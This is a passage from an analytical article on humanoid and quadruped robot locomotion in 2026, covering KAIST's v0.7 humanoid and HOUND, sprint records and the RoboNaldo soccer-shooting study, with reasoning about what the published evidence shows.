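James-Rodil writes that the robot can cross uneven ground without relying on cameras, but a picture caption in the same article describes it as tracking the ball. The two statements probably have different origins. The first is about walking, not kicking, and matches the 2025 video, in which tech360.tv reported that the legs walked over debris and steps without cameras. The picture can't confirm the caption, because a still of a foot beside a ball looks the same whether or not the robot can see the ball.

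The simplest explanation is that someone placed the ball on a known spot in front of the robot. This works best over a short distance. If the robot's heading is wrong by two degrees, it ends up 3.5 centimetres to one side after 1 metre and 17 centimetres after 5 metres. A soccer ball is 22 centimetres wide, so a 3.5-centimetre error hardly matters, but with a 17-centimetre error the robot could only graze the ball. After a 20-metre run, it would be 70 centimetres off and miss the ball.

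*RoboNaldo*, a study of humanoid soccer shooting by Zhong, Lu and colleagues, identifies a related weakness in motion tracking. A policy that follows one fixed kick adapts poorly when the ball's position or the timing of the strike varies. If v0.7 learned its kick from a human recording in the standard way, it probably had this weakness too, and the engineers had good reason to place the ball carefully.

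A person could also have steered the robot to the ball and then triggered the kick. Park's group already steered its hopper with a joystick. Timing the kick would be difficult at a run, because people take about 0.2 seconds to react to something they see, and a robot running at 3 metres per second covers 60 centimetres in that time. At a slow walk of 0.5 metres per second, it covers only 10 centimetres. An operator would therefore want to slow the robot down before the kick, or stop it and trigger a rehearsed kick.

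Onboard vision would be the most impressive explanation, because the robot would have to find the ball on camera, calculate its position relative to the kicking foot and adjust its last steps. The camera shakes as the robot runs, and the ball drops out of view just before the strike. For a camera 1.5 metres above the ground, a ball half a metre ahead is about 70 degrees below horizontal.

Park's group has experience with machines that respond to their surroundings, such as HOUND with the terrain-sensing controller that KAIST announced in July. But stairs and gaps don't move, and HOUND doesn't have to strike them with one foot at the right moment, as a robot kicking a moving ball does.

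The division of labour on the humanoid also makes it less likely that the robot used onboard vision in March. The 2025 plan gave navigation to Myung's group and vision for handling objects to Lim's. The programme for the October event still divided the work between teams. 정 writes that Myung's team was to present navigation by camera and lidar, while Park's team was to present a humanoid that carries loads. The teams could have combined their work on v0.7 by March, but neither KAIST nor the press has reported that they did.

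A motion capture system beside the field is another possibility, but sunlight can interfere with its cameras, and nobody has mentioned one at this test.

On this evidence, a person most likely placed the ball, steered the robot or did both. Footage of a single step and a swing would be consistent with a ball placed on a known spot. But if the robot ran 20 metres and struck the ball cleanly without slowing down, something must have corrected its course on the way, and a human operator would have found that difficult.

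Moving the ball between attempts would provide much better evidence, especially if the team also counted the misses. *Learning Agile Striker Skills for Humanoid Soccer Robots from Noisy Sensory Input* (2025) reports tests of a real robot with five arrangements of ball and goal, in which it succeeded in two-thirds of its attempts on average.

### What a single good take can prove

If v0.7 ran, jumped and kicked even once, its actuators can deliver the torque and speed those movements need, at least for a few seconds, and its frame and gears survived the landings. One success is still weak evidence of reliability, because a robot can keep its balance by luck.

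The setting makes this more impressive than the 2025 video. In that video, the legs ran indoors on a flat treadmill belt, with cables attached. James-Rodil and Tech Edition mention no treadmill, cables or support frame on the soccer field. Turf gives way unevenly, so the foot can tilt a little differently at every step. The group also had to trust the robot enough to let it run where a fall could damage it.

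One machine did all of this, which is also significant because the same gears have to provide high knee torque for a jump and let the leg swing quickly for a fast run or kick. A robot built only to run could have lighter legs and a lower gear ratio. However, engineers can use a separate policy for each movement and load a new one between clips. KAIST has not said whether v0.7 used one policy or several.

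Finally, the group built its own robot. Many laboratories that study humanoid running and soccer buy a robot already tested by its manufacturer, such as the Unitree G1, and write only the software. KAIST's entry for its humanoid describes a full-size robot for dynamic locomotion with a "fully custom actuator system". A fault in a motor, a gearbox, a circuit board or the policy could have stopped the run, and Park's group was responsible for all four.

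## The rest of 2026: how fast other humanoids run and how well they shoot

KAIST's lower-body platform would take about 31 seconds to run 100 metres at its announced top speed of 3.25 metres per second. Several groups ran humanoids over that distance in 2026, and by the end of August the fastest took less than 9 seconds. A slower run is more useful for judging KAIST's robot, because the engineers behind that run published how they trained and timed their robot and what kept it from going faster.

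### A 100-metre sprint in 14 seconds

*Push the Limit* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a humanoid from Noetix Robotics that is 1.8 metres tall and has 17 joints: ten in the legs, one at the waist and six in the arms. Its leg actuators deliver up to 330 newton-metres of torque, about as much as the knee of KAIST's hopper. But they can turn at 19 radians per second without a load, while the hopper's knee reaches at most 10. A sprinter's leg has to fold and straighten very quickly between steps, so a strong but slow joint limits running speed.

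The team started with 268 seconds of motion capture of people standing, turning on the spot, walking and running, which it retargeted to the robot. A second network, called a discriminator, learned to tell very short pieces of the robot's movement from pieces of the recordings, and the policy received a style reward when its movement resembled the recorded human movement. Because this method did not use motion tracking, the policy could vary its timing, which it needed to do to run at speeds the recordings did not cover. Style made up a fifth of the total reward, and the rest depended on speed, direction and the usual penalties for high torque and jerky commands.

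The robot had a separate discriminator for each of the four skills. When the team replaced them with a single one, the robot could barely turn on the spot. When commanded to turn at 0.6 radians per second, it turned at 0.08 and kept both feet on the ground 97% of the time. The single discriminator only scored how human a movement looked, so it didn't penalize the robot for standing still.

Fast turns needed a different reward too. A runner's torso twists left and right with every stride, so its turning rate swings back and forth even on a straight track. A policy that earns reward for a steady turning rate has to fight its own stride. For commands of 2 metres per second or more, the team therefore rewarded the direction in which the robot was travelling:

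reward = exp(−e / 0.49) − 0.1 × e, where e = 1 − cos(angle between actual and desired direction)

The reward is 0.97 out of 1 for a robot 10 degrees off course, 0.52 for one 45 degrees off, and almost nothing for one running at right angles to its target. Torso twist hardly affects this reward, because the body as a whole changes direction much more slowly.

In simulation, the team told the robot to run at 6.5 metres per second on a curve with a radius of 18.6 metres. With the new reward, it leaned its trunk more than 13 degrees into the turn and ran a curve with a radius of 24.2 metres. With the conventional reward, it stayed almost upright and ran a curve with a radius of 147 metres, a path that is nearly straight at the scale of a soccer field.

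The real robot leaned more than 25 degrees in a turn at a commanded speed of 5.5 metres per second. If its whole body held that angle, the turn's radius would be about 6.6 metres and the friction coefficient between its feet and the ground would have to be about 0.47. The team did not reward leaning. The policy learned to lean as a way to turn without falling.

The policy received the last ten sets of sensor readings, covering a fifth of a second, and used an attention mechanism to give more weight to the most informative ones. Attention is also central to language models, though this network has fewer than half a million adjustable numbers. A simpler network given the same readings reached only about 6 metres per second in simulation. Two other networks designed for sequences matched the attention network on the straight but ran curves about twice as wide.

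Training took about 15 hours on eight graphics cards, with 32,768 simulated robots practising at once. The policy then ran on the real robot without further training.

The team measured 100 metres on an athletics track with a tape and timed the run from video frames. The robot finished in 14 seconds, an average of 7.14 metres per second. It had the same actuators as the robot in the other experiments but weighed 60 kilograms instead of 70. Its average was slightly higher than the commanded speed of 7.0 metres per second. If the team rounded the time to the nearest second, the true average was between 6.9 and 7.4, which could explain the difference.

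A second robot, 1.36 metres tall and weighing 40 kilograms, had smaller actuators than the first but learned to run by the same method. It ran 100 metres in 22 seconds, or 4.55 metres per second. The team published only one timed run for each robot, which is too few to calculate a success rate.

Both robots had reached the limits of their motors. At the highest speed the team tested on hardware, the larger robot used about 99% of the available torque in its hips and knees and about 90% in its ankles, which left little for recovering from a disturbance. In simulation, the team abruptly changed the robot's speed by 1 metre per second, as a hard shove would. At 5.5 metres per second, it recovered from all 50 backward and all 50 sideways shoves. At 6.5 metres per second, it recovered from only 56% of the backward shoves and 72% of the sideways ones. A robot may therefore need to move much more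 slowly among people or on rough ground than it can run on a clear track.

### Peak speeds from videos

Other developers announced higher speeds, but most were peak speeds. In February 2026, Zhejiang University and a Shanghai company presented Bolt, a humanoid they said had reached 10 metres per second. China Daily's *World's fastest humanoid robot unveiled, given Usain Bolt namesake* (2026) gives its height as 175 centimetres and its weight as 75 kilograms, the same weight KAIST announced for its platform. The speed figure came from a speedometer in the demonstration video. CGTN (2026) added that the robot could in theory run 100 metres in 10 seconds, but it would have to cross the starting line at full speed.

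Two months later, Unitree, which makes the G1, reported a speed of 10.1 metres per second for its larger H1. According to *Humanoid Robots Are Getting Faster* (Priyadarshini, 2026), the robot passed a timing device on an athletics track, and Unitree acknowledged that the reading might contain an error. heise online's *Unitree's humanoid H1 robot reaches 10.1 m/s in the 100m sprint* reports that the company gave no time for the full 100 metres and that the robot drifted so far off its line that it would probably have been disqualified from a race.

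Peak speed is a poor guide to race time because the robot first has to reach that speed. If the H1 accelerated steadily to 10.1 metres per second over five seconds and then held it, the robot would take about 12.4 seconds to run 100 metres, an average of 8.1 metres per second.

This H1 also differed from the one customers can buy. *China's Unitree Sets 10 m/s Humanoid Robot Record; Industry Debates Practicality* (Hu, 2026) reports that Unitree used a specially modified robot on 11 April, during a test event for a half-marathon in Beijing. *Unitree's H1 robot runs 10 meters per second* (Wang, 2026) adds that the company had removed the robot's head and hands to make it faster.

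### Races against the clock

The half-marathon on 19 April gave a much better measurement of speed, because a brief peak makes little difference over 21.1 kilometres. A robot called Lightning, from the smartphone company Honor, won in 50 minutes and 26 seconds while navigating by itself. That is an average of 7.0 metres per second, almost the speed of the Noetix sprint. The human world record is 57 minutes and 20 seconds. At 3.25 metres per second, a robot would need an hour and 48 minutes.

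Another Lightning finished sooner, in 48 minutes and 19 seconds, but a person was steering it by remote control. The organisers multiplied the times of remote-controlled robots by 1.2, which raised its time to almost 58 minutes (CGTN, 2026).

A similar rule makes the best-known result of 2025 misleading. Tiangong Ultra won the 100 metres at the first World Humanoid Robot Games, held in Beijing that August, with an official time of 21.50 seconds. It actually took 26.87 seconds, but the organisers multiplied its time by 0.8 because it ran without a human operator. According to People's Daily (2025), an H1 crossed the line first.

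The unadjusted time works out to an average of 3.7 metres per second. KAIST announced a speed of 3.25 metres per second a month later, so at that point its humanoid was not much slower than a champion.

A year later, Xinhua's *Humanoid robot beats men's 100m world record in Beijing* (2026) reported that Tiangong Ultra ran 100 metres in 9.39 seconds at the second Games on 22 August, beating Usain Bolt's 9.58. The same model ran 8.86 seconds on 25 August and 8.64 in the final the next day, an average of 11.6 metres per second. Beijing Municipal Government's *2nd World Humanoid Robot Games Conclude* (2026) confirms the winning time and gives 11.98 seconds for the best robot in the class for smaller machines. The winner of the 1,500 metres took 2 minutes and 21.64 seconds, an average of 10.6 metres per second, so these robots could hold most of their sprinting speed for more than two minutes.

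These are the best race results of the year, but only the organisers certified them. Carveth, in *Humanoid Robot Runs 9.39, Beating Usain Bolt's 100m World Record by 0.19*, notes that no independent body ratified the opening run, and that the federation behind the event grew out of the event. An error large enough to matter here is unlikely. Even if the clock had been a full second wrong, the robot would have run about three times as fast as KAIST's platform. Fortune (2026) reported Honor's claim of 9.32 seconds with a peak of 14.5 metres per second, but this is weaker evidence because it came from the company and described a trial before the Games.

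### Allowing for size

Longer legs make it easier to run fast, so a fair comparison has to allow for size. Engineers and biologists use the Froude number for this:

Froude number = speed² / (g × leg length)

In walking, the body swings over the standing leg in an arc, like an upside-down pendulum. Staying on the arc takes an acceleration of speed²/leg length towards the foot, and gravity can supply at most g. The Froude number is the required acceleration divided by g. Above 1, gravity is too weak to keep the body on the arc and the walker has to run, though people usually start running at about 0.5. Two runners of different sizes with the same Froude number are moving at similar speeds for their size.

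Few developers publish leg lengths. The table uses 0.84 metres for KAIST's platform, the length of the hopper's leg, and the 0.8 metres that Unitree gives for the H1. For the others, it uses an assumed leg length of half the robot's height. The Beijing Municipal Government's *World's First Humanoid Robot Half Marathon Kicks off in Beijing* (2025) put an earlier version of Tiangong Ultra at about 1.8 metres tall, but the sprint version may differ.

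| Robot | Speed in metres per second | Type of speed | Leg length in metres | Froude number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KAIST lower-body platform | 3.25 | Announced top speed | 0.84 | 1.3 |
| Unitree G1 with Caltech's policy | 3.3 | Top speed | 0.66 | 1.7 |
| Smaller Noetix robot | 4.55 | 100-metre average | 0.68 | 3.1 |
| Larger Noetix robot | 7.14 | 100-metre average | 0.90 | 5.8 |
| Unitree H1, modified | 10.1 | Peak | 0.80 | 13.0 |
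| Tiangong Ultra | 11.6 | 100-metre average | 0.90 | 15.2 |

KAIST's humanoid and the G1 ran at almost the same speed, but the G1 is much shorter, so it ran faster for its size.

The Noetix robot's larger size explains very little of its speed advantage over KAIST's. If KAIST's robot had 0.9-metre legs and kept its current Froude number, its speed would rise only from 3.25 to 3.36 metres per second. The leg lengths are assumed, but if the Noetix robot's legs were 10 centimetres longer or shorter, its Froude number would be between 5.2 and 6.5, still at least four times KAIST's.

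### Why the fastest robots are a poor yardstick

Weight is a bigger problem for the comparison than leg length. The Noetix team took 10 kilograms off its robot for the timed run, and Unitree took off its robot's head and hands. In Live Science's *Faster than Usain Bolt* (2026), Scott Walter, a robotics analyst at an investment fund, called the fastest robots at the Games "barely humanoid". He said their builders had removed many joints from the arms, hips and ankles and moved the remaining weight higher up the legs.

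The sprinters were also built for a single purpose. Walter said that they could accelerate in a straight line but could not stop without crashing. That can't be true of every robot at the Games, because the 400 and 1,500 metres include curves. Associated Press' *A robot sprinter shatters a 100-meter record again as sparks fly* (2026) describes how several sprinters, including the winner, ran into a padded barrier after the finish. Sparks flew from some, staff sprayed them with fire extinguishers, and almost all left the track on stretchers. v0.7, by contrast, had to stop, turn and kick a ball, and its builders wanted to use it again.

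KAIST's group wanted a robot that could work in industry, and a joint that suits heavy work is not ideal for sprinting. The hopper's knee is strong but slow, and a similar knee may be one reason the platform got no faster than 3.25 metres per second. This is an inference, since KAIST hasn't published details of the platform's gears or said what limited its speed.

*GaitSpan* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains one policy to change smoothly from walking to jogging to running as the commanded speed rises, rather than aiming for a high top speed. The researchers took an already trained walking policy that follows an internal clock, ran it with several clocks of different speeds, and trained one network to blend the results and another to add corrections. The policy trained only on flat and slightly uneven ground but also worked outdoors on other surfaces, including sand. The study's example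 range of commanded speeds ends at 2.2 metres per second, well below KAIST's figure, but changing gait on unfamiliar ground is arguably more useful than a faster sprint.

The test conditions also differed, because the racers had to accelerate from a standstill and KAIST's platform, on its treadmill, did not. v0.7, with its added arms and torso, may have run faster or slower than 3.25 metres per second, but nothing in the press accounts suggests a speed near 7.

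### RoboNaldo: learning to shoot at a target

v0.7's kick left open how the robot found the ball and whether it could aim. Zhong and colleagues addressed both problems in June 2026 with RoboNaldo, a method that taught a 35-kilogram G1 to shoot a full-size soccer ball at a chosen point.

Training has three stages, and each later stage starts from the policy trained in the one before. In the first stage, which uses no ball, the policy learns by motion tracking to copy one side-foot kick that the team took from a video of a person. The robot learns to swing one leg while balancing on the other.

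In the second stage, the team adds a stationary ball and a target. The ball's position changes between attempts, so the robot has to adapt its steps and swing.

The third stage adds balls that roll towards the robot at up to 5 metres per second. A simple planner steers the robot, predicts the ball's path 0.4 seconds ahead and triggers the kick if the ball will pass within 25 centimetres of the spot where the foot can strike it. The attempt counts as finished only once the robot has recovered its balance. When the robot was close to the ball, the team cut the reward for matching the recorded foot speed to 5% of its normal value, but kept 60% of the reward for matching the body's orientation. The foot could then go wherever the shot required while the body still moved as in the recording.

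A kick is difficult to learn because the foot touches the ball so briefly. In the simulator, contact lasts 15 to 25 milliseconds and the policy sends new commands every 20, so the ball is gone before the robot can react to the touch. The policy also gets feedback on where the shot went only after it has sent many more commands.

The team shortened this delay by calculating where the ball would cross the goal line from its position and velocity right after the kick:

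time to goal line = distance / speed towards goal

height at goal line = current height + upward speed × time − ½ × g × time²

A ball moving at 7.5 metres per second towards a goal line 3 metres away arrives after 0.4 seconds. In that time, a sideways speed of 1 metre per second carries it 40 centimetres to one side, and gravity pulls it down by 78 centimetres. The policy could receive a reward for good aim right away, before the ball lands.

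In simulation, with the target 5 metres away, the robot stayed on its feet almost every time after only the first stage of training, but it touched the ball in just 28% of attempts. After the second stage it touched a stationary ball 82% of the time, and its shots missed the target by 0.9 metres on average. When the team skipped the first stage, the robot fell in nearly every attempt. It touched moving balls only 15% of the time after the second stage, compared with 79% after the third. These results support the suspicion that a kick learned only from a recording depends on someone placing the ball in the right spot.

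### Finding the ball

The real G1 used only onboard sensors and processors. The team chose a ball whose surface reflects light straight back to its source, so a lidar on the robot's head could locate it at close range by its unusually bright reflections. An infrared camera on the chest detected the same bright ball further away and also read printed markers, similar to QR codes, on the target.

The lidar scans about ten times a second, and a ball rolling at 5 metres per second travels 50 centimetres between scans. A Kalman filter, a standard method for combining noisy measurements, merged the readings from both sensors and estimated the ball's position between readings by assuming it kept rolling at the same speed.

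The special ball made this much easier. The team had also tried to find the ball in ordinary colour images, but one method was unreliable when the lighting or background changed, and the other lost the ball when fast movement blurred it. Zhong and colleagues list recognising an ordinary ball as future work. This difficulty makes it less likely that v0.7 found its ball by camera while running in March, since its builders would probably have mentioned it.

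### How well the G1 shot

The team counted every recorded attempt, including those in which the robot missed the ball:

| | Stationary ball | Ball passed by a person |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts | 136 | 27 |
| Robot launched the ball | 124 (91%) | 20 (74%) |
| Robot stayed on its feet | 136 (100%) | 24 (89%) |
| Average miss from 3 metres | 0.73 metres | 0.86 metres |
| Launched shots within 1 metre of target | 81% | 70% |
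| Average ball speed | 7.4 metres per second | 7.1 metres per second |

The accuracy figures exclude attempts in which the robot failed to launch the ball. If those count as misses, the ball landed within a metre of the target in 74% of attempts with a stationary ball and 52% with a moving one. The team attributes the lower rate for moving balls mainly to kick timing and uneven passes.

An average miss of 0.73 metres from 3 metres away is an error of about 14 degrees. From the penalty spot, the same angle would put the ball 2.7 metres from its target. A shot aimed at the middle of a full-size goal would usually go in, but one aimed at a corner would often miss. In simulation, the average error was equivalent to about 10 degrees, so the policy lost some accuracy on the real robot.

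Zhong and colleagues report that the hardest shot left the foot at 13.1 metres per second and landed 17 centimetres from the target. They put that speed at 59% of the typical shot speed in men's professional matches and 71% in women's.

The robot also took shots outdoors on artificial soccer turf, a flatter artificial hockey field and natural grass, using the same policy and sensors as indoors. The system worked on grass, but the team published no separate accuracy figures for that surface, so it is unclear how much accuracy the robot lost there.

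### Atlas and the Ghost Rabona

Hyundai, which owns Boston Dynamics and sponsored the 2026 World Cup, released five short advertising videos between 25 and 29 May in which the humanoid Atlas learns to play soccer (Quartz, 2026). The series ends with an elaborate kick called the "Ghost Rabona". Atlas pretends to step over the ball, jumps, lands, and kicks the ball with one leg crossed behind the other.

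Shu and Abe, two engineers at Boston Dynamics, explained the training on the company's blog. They used motion capture to record a soccer player performing the trick, and Shu wore the suit himself for some of the simpler drills. They adapted the movements to Atlas's body and trained policies to imitate them in thousands of parallel simulations. They said the robot gained a year of practice in 24 hours and that almost all of the skills worked on the real machine at the first attempt.

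A year of simulated practice in a day is ordinary for the field. Park's team reported the same amount in about four hours. Zhong and colleagues ran 4,096 simulated robots for up to 100,000 rounds per stage, with 24 commands in each round. At 50 commands a second, that is up to about six years of practice per stage, on a consumer graphics card. Simulated years are a poor measure of skill, because a robot can spend much of its practice falling over.

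The figure also doesn't measure how long the kick took to develop. Hyundai's *School of Football* mentions "weeks of Reinforcement Learning". Both can be true if the engineers repeatedly trained for a day, looked at the result and changed the reward.

Hyundai says it used no computer-generated imagery, and there is no particular reason to doubt that Atlas performed the kick. The claim about first attempts is harder to assess, because it comes from the companies that made the advertisement, and they don't say how many skills or attempts there were. Lee (2026), in *Hyundai Motor's soccer robot learns year of skills in 1 day*, restated the claim as Atlas performing the moves "reliably on its first attempt", but a first attempt can't show reliability.

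Hyundai's *The Beautiful Game* stresses that a soccer player has to perceive a moving ball, but neither Hyundai nor the two engineers describe a sensor that located the ball for Atlas. In the training they describe, the robot is rewarded for imitating a recording. The Ghost Rabona may therefore have been a rehearsed movement with the ball in a fixed place. Both it and v0.7's simpler kick are better evidence of strength and balance than of skill with a ball.

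### Measurements missing from the KAIST footage

Running speed is the easiest of these to measure. Huang and colleagues needed only a tape measure and a video with timestamps, and KAIST's group had a soccer field and a camera. A time over 50 metres from a standing start would show how fast v0.7 runs with its upper body attached. The angle of its lean and the radius of its turn, measured from the same video, would show how well it changes direction.

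Motor data would take more work but be more informative. The Noetix team recorded how much of the available torque each joint used, so it knows that stronger actuators would make its robot faster. Park's group published similar data for HOUND's knee in 2023. Without such data for v0.7, nobody outside the laboratory can tell how close to its limit the robot was running.

A count of attempts would settle much of the argument about repeatability. The G1 stayed on its feet in all 136 shots at a stationary ball, which rules out a rate of staying upright below about 98%, by the formula used earlier for runs of successes. It fell in three of its 27 attempts at a moving ball, which an edited video could have hidden.

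Zhong and colleagues recorded the position of the ball, the target, the miss distance and the speed of the shot. KAIST released none of these measurements for v0.7, nor the height of its jump. For comparison, the best standing high jump by a humanoid at the Games in August was 2.88 metres.

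## April to December 2026: carrying loads, seeing terrain and the route to paid work

Park's group is building its humanoid for factories, where the load a robot can carry matters more than its speed, and one that can lift only light objects would be of little use. In April 2026, Popular Science reported a target of 25 kilograms or more, well above what most humanoids on the market can carry. Park chose the figure with South Korea's labour shortage in mind. The country has one of the world's largest manufacturing sectors, but its skilled workers are ageing and few young people want welding or assembly jobs.

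### The humanoid in October

Two reports from October give lower figures, though neither describes a test. In a preview of the event on 13 October, 정 wrote that Park's team would present a humanoid able to carry at least 15 kilograms. A week later, after the parliamentary audit, 박 reported that the group's humanoid was 180 centimetres tall, weighed 72.5 kilograms and could lift 20 kilograms. The two loads are compatible, because a robot may be able to lift more while standing than it can carry while walking.

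A load held in front of the body moves the robot's centre of mass forward. If a 72.5-kilogram robot holds a 20-kilogram load 40 centimetres in front of its own centre of mass, the combined centre of mass moves forward by 20 × 40 / 92.5, or nearly 9 centimetres. With 25 kilograms, it moves about 10. The foot of the group's one-legged hopper is 20 centimetres long, and a foot of that size extends only 10 centimetres from its middle to the toes. The robot would have to lean back or hold the load closer to avoid tipping over.

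Other Korean humanoids have lifted smaller loads. AeiROBOT's Alice M5 lifted an 8-kilogram dumbbell in a demonstration at a trade fair in November, according to 설 (2026), in *'K팝 칼군무 추고 8kg 덤벨까지'⋯2026 로보월드 달군 K-로봇*, though it may be able to lift more.

The 75 kilograms KAIST announced in 2025 seems to have been for the planned full robot, not the legs alone, because the complete humanoid described in October weighs slightly less. Its height of 180 centimetres is 15 more than KAIST announced in 2025. Either the group changed the design, or the earlier height was never that of the finished machine. The October articles don't give a version number, so the robot may be v0.7 or a successor.

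The group has clearly met only one of the goals it set in 2025:

| Goal from 2025 | Latest published result |
|---|---|
| Add an upper body | Done by March 2026 |
| Carry heavy objects | 15 kilograms or more carried, 20 lifted |
| Run at 4.0 metres per second | Nothing above 3.5 |
| Climb steps of more than 40 centimetres | Nothing above the "more than 30" of 2025 |
| Climb a ladder | Not reported |
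| Turn valves, open doors, push carts | Not reported |

KAIST has not reported a failure at any of these either, so it is unknown whether the last four were met. If lifting counts toward the April target, the payload is 5 kilograms short.

The audit tested the robot's balance but not its strength. 정 reported that Hwang Jung-a, the lawmaker who pushed the robot, told the committee that it moved with motions its AI had learned by itself. This is a fair description of the joint commands, although people still choose the movement and write the reward. The robot began its moonwalk as soon as Hwang announced it, so an operator probably gave the cue.

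### How HOUND chooses its gait

Factories and shipyards have steps, gaps and objects on the floor. Park's group has published a method for crossing such terrain, but for its four-legged robot, HOUND. *Agile perceptive multi-skill locomotion for quadrupedal robots in the wild* (Kang, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes a controller that senses the ground ahead and chooses between a trot and a bound, in which the front legs land together, then the hind legs. Most earlier controllers either ran fast on fairly flat ground or crossed obstacles at about 1 metre per second.

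The team calculated the running examples it needed for training, because recordings of animals on varied terrain are expensive to collect and don't include joint torques. DynaFlow also addresses the lack of torque data, but by a different method.

The calculation treats HOUND as a single rigid block seen from the side, which can move forwards, rise and fall, and tilt. The front and hind legs push on the block with forces that follow smooth curves. A computer then looks for a starting height, tilt and tilting speed to which the block returns at the end of the stride. For bounding, it minimises

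penalty = (change in height)² + (change in tilt)² + 0.5 × (change in tilting speed)² + (largest tilt)²

where each change is the difference between the start and end of the stride. A stride that ended 2 centimetres lower than it began would leave the robot 20 centimetres lower after ten repetitions.

The model is so simple that the computer solves a stride in about 22 millionths of a second. The team produced 180,000 strides, half trots and half bounds, at speeds of up to 7 metres per second. Together they make up 15.5 hours of motion. The whole process took eight minutes, but the solving took only about four seconds. Most of the rest must have gone on preparing and saving the data.

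In the next stage, pretraining, networks learned from these examples before any trial and error. One network learned to compress three successive snapshots of the robot's motion, 207 numbers in total, into a code of 16 numbers. Two other networks, a decoder for trotting and a decoder for bounding, learned to turn the code into torques for HOUND's 12 joints. Almost any code produces something like part of a stride, whereas random torques would make the robot collapse.

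The policy then learned to use the dials through reinforcement learning in simulation. A hundred times a second it sets the 16 dials and adds a correction for each joint. Twice a second it can also switch gaits. The torque at each joint is

torque = decoder torque + 80 × (resting angle + 0.2 × correction − actual angle) − 2 × joint speed

If a joint is still and at its resting angle, a correction of 1 adds 16 newton-metres of torque. The corrections matter most for movements missing from the examples. The side view contains no sideways leg movement, for instance, so when HOUND turns on the spot, the corrections supply all the torque at the joints that swing its legs outwards. When it jumps a log, which no example included, they supply more of the torque than in ordinary running.

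The simulated terrain became harder as the policy improved, with hurdles of up to 79 centimetres and gaps of up to 1.5 metres. Early in training, the team penalised the policy for using one gait much more than the other, because it might otherwise have settled on whichever gait it learned first. They then phased the penalty out.

### Seeing far enough ahead

In simulation, the policy received the exact heights of the ground around it, which no real sensor provides, so the team trained another network to produce the same summary of the terrain from a depth camera and a lidar.

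HOUND needs both a depth camera and a lidar because of its speed. It chooses a gait every half second, so at 4 metres per second it travels 4 metres in two decisions. The depth camera works only to about 3 metres, so the lidar covers the ground up to 5 metres ahead. In simulation, the policy with both sensors succeeded more often than a policy with either sensor alone.

Landings shook the robot at more than ten times the acceleration of gravity, which sometimes made the lidar give bad readings or shut down. A 3D-printed damper between the lidar and the robot's head solved the problem. Other humanoids that run with a lidar on their heads may need a similar damper.

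### What HOUND achieved

HOUND completed a 1.1-kilometre campus route with stairs, grass and ramps, and 340 metres of forest with fallen trees and exposed roots. Indoors, it leapt over a 60-centimetre step and jumped down from a 90-centimetre one. At the same commanded speed of 2 metres per second, it trotted over a 17.5-centimetre obstacle and bounded over a 44-centimetre one. It also kept its balance when a leg broke during a walk, although it had not been trained for that.

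KAIST announced that HOUND reached a peak speed of 6 metres per second on rugged terrain with obstacles. Kang and colleagues report that it did so while jumping down three steps, just before it hit the ground. If the figure includes downward speed, much of it comes from falling. A 90-centimetre drop adds 4.2 metres per second downwards, which combines with the commanded forward speed of 4.3 to make 6.0. The peak of 4.25 metres per second over the 60-centimetre step better indicates how fast HOUND crosses obstacles.

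The benefit of choosing a gait shows up mainly in the bad cases. In simulation, the team compared the full policy with versions restricted to one gait, on seven terrains and in three speed ranges:

| | Free choice | Trot only | Bound only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of comparisons won | 44% | 24% | 32% |
| Average shortfall from the best score | 5% | 25% | 13% |
| Worst score (out of 1) | 0.71 | 0.03 | 0.14 |

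The policy with a free choice lost more than half of the comparisons, but it was never far behind. That consistency is more useful to a robot crossing unknown ground than an occasional best score.

When the team switched off the decoder torque in simulation, the success rate fell from 94.6% to 2.9%. Some drop was inevitable because the policy had learned to rely on that torque, so the comparison with a policy trained from scratch is more informative. That policy used about as much energy, but its success varied widely between terrains.

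All these success rates come from simulation. Kang and colleagues describe completed runs on the outdoor routes but don't give the number of attempts. HOUND received a speed and direction and worked out only how to move its legs. The team leaves route planning to future work.

### What a humanoid version would need

Kang and colleagues say that the method could work for humanoids if engineers generated new strides for each robot. They have tried an early version on HOUND while it walked on two legs. The government programme that funds the group's humanoid also helped fund this project, so the group seems to plan to use the method on that robot.

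The flat side view would have to change first. It suits a four-legged robot, which has feet down on both sides when it trots and lands on a pair of feet when it bounds. A humanoid stands on one foot for much of each stride, with its weight to one side of that foot, so it starts to fall sideways at every step. The examples would have to include sideways motion, which would make each stride slower to calculate. Treating the body as one rigid block would also be less accurate, since swinging arms and heavy legs shift and turn the trunk.

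The HOUND study didn't include fast turns either, a skill the v0.7 humanoid needed to change direction on the soccer field. Above 2 metres per second, the team trained HOUND with commanded headings within about 3 degrees of straight ahead.

Footholds are harder to find for a humanoid than for HOUND. HOUND's small rounded feet can land on an edge or a root, but a flat foot 20 centimetres long needs a patch of ground nearly that size, and the robot has to estimate the patch's slope before stepping. A box in the robot's arms would block part of its view of that patch. The robot could use sensor data from a few steps earlier, or carry a second sensor below the load.

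### From a demonstration to evidence: RAIBO2

RAIBO2, another KAIST robot, is an example of how to back up an impressive run with evidence. The four-legged robot comes from Jemin Hwangbo's group, which was also responsible for the arms of Park's humanoid. In November 2024 it ran a full marathon in Sangju, South Korea, in 4 hours, 19 minutes and 52 seconds without recharging, averaging 2.7 metres per second.

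According to *42.195km 마라톤 완주 로봇, 이젠 상용화로 간다* (정, 2026), the robot logged its voltage, current, temperature and battery state throughout the race, matched to GPS readings of its position, speed and altitude. The group filmed the entire run and entered the robot as an official participant, so the race organisers recorded its split times. *Nature* published the study on 23 September 2026, almost two years after the race.

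The logs are more useful than the finish because they can show how close the robot came to its limits. For example, if the motors stopped getting hotter after an hour, they could probably have run for longer, but if they were still heating up at the finish, a slightly longer course might have stopped the robot. Other engineers can also use the energy figures to check the group's explanation of why the robot got so far.

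RAIBO2 is still one research machine that the group built by hand. As a product, every unit would have to perform equally well, cost less to make, and withstand water, dust, heat, cold, shocks and electrical interference. Raion Robotics, a company that grew out of Hwangbo's laboratory, is working on this.

### Shared technology and home-built robots

On 13 October, KAIST announced that the university as a whole would develop technology for many kinds of robots and industries rather than concentrate on one humanoid (Lee, 2026, *KAIST unveils physical AI strategy to take robotics beyond humanoids*). Its president, Choongsik Bae, made the announcement wearing a powered exoskeleton that tracked his gait and balance. He argued that the competition is about how effectively AI can work in different physical settings, not how closely a robot resembles a person.

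The shared technologies listed in 정's preview include precise actuators and software for movement and perception. According to 정 (2026), in *KAIST-엔비디아, 피지컬 AI 테크놀로지센터 설립*, the first goal of a joint project with NVIDIA is also a shared technology, a model of human movement trained on large amounts of motion data that could serve both exoskeletons and humanoids.

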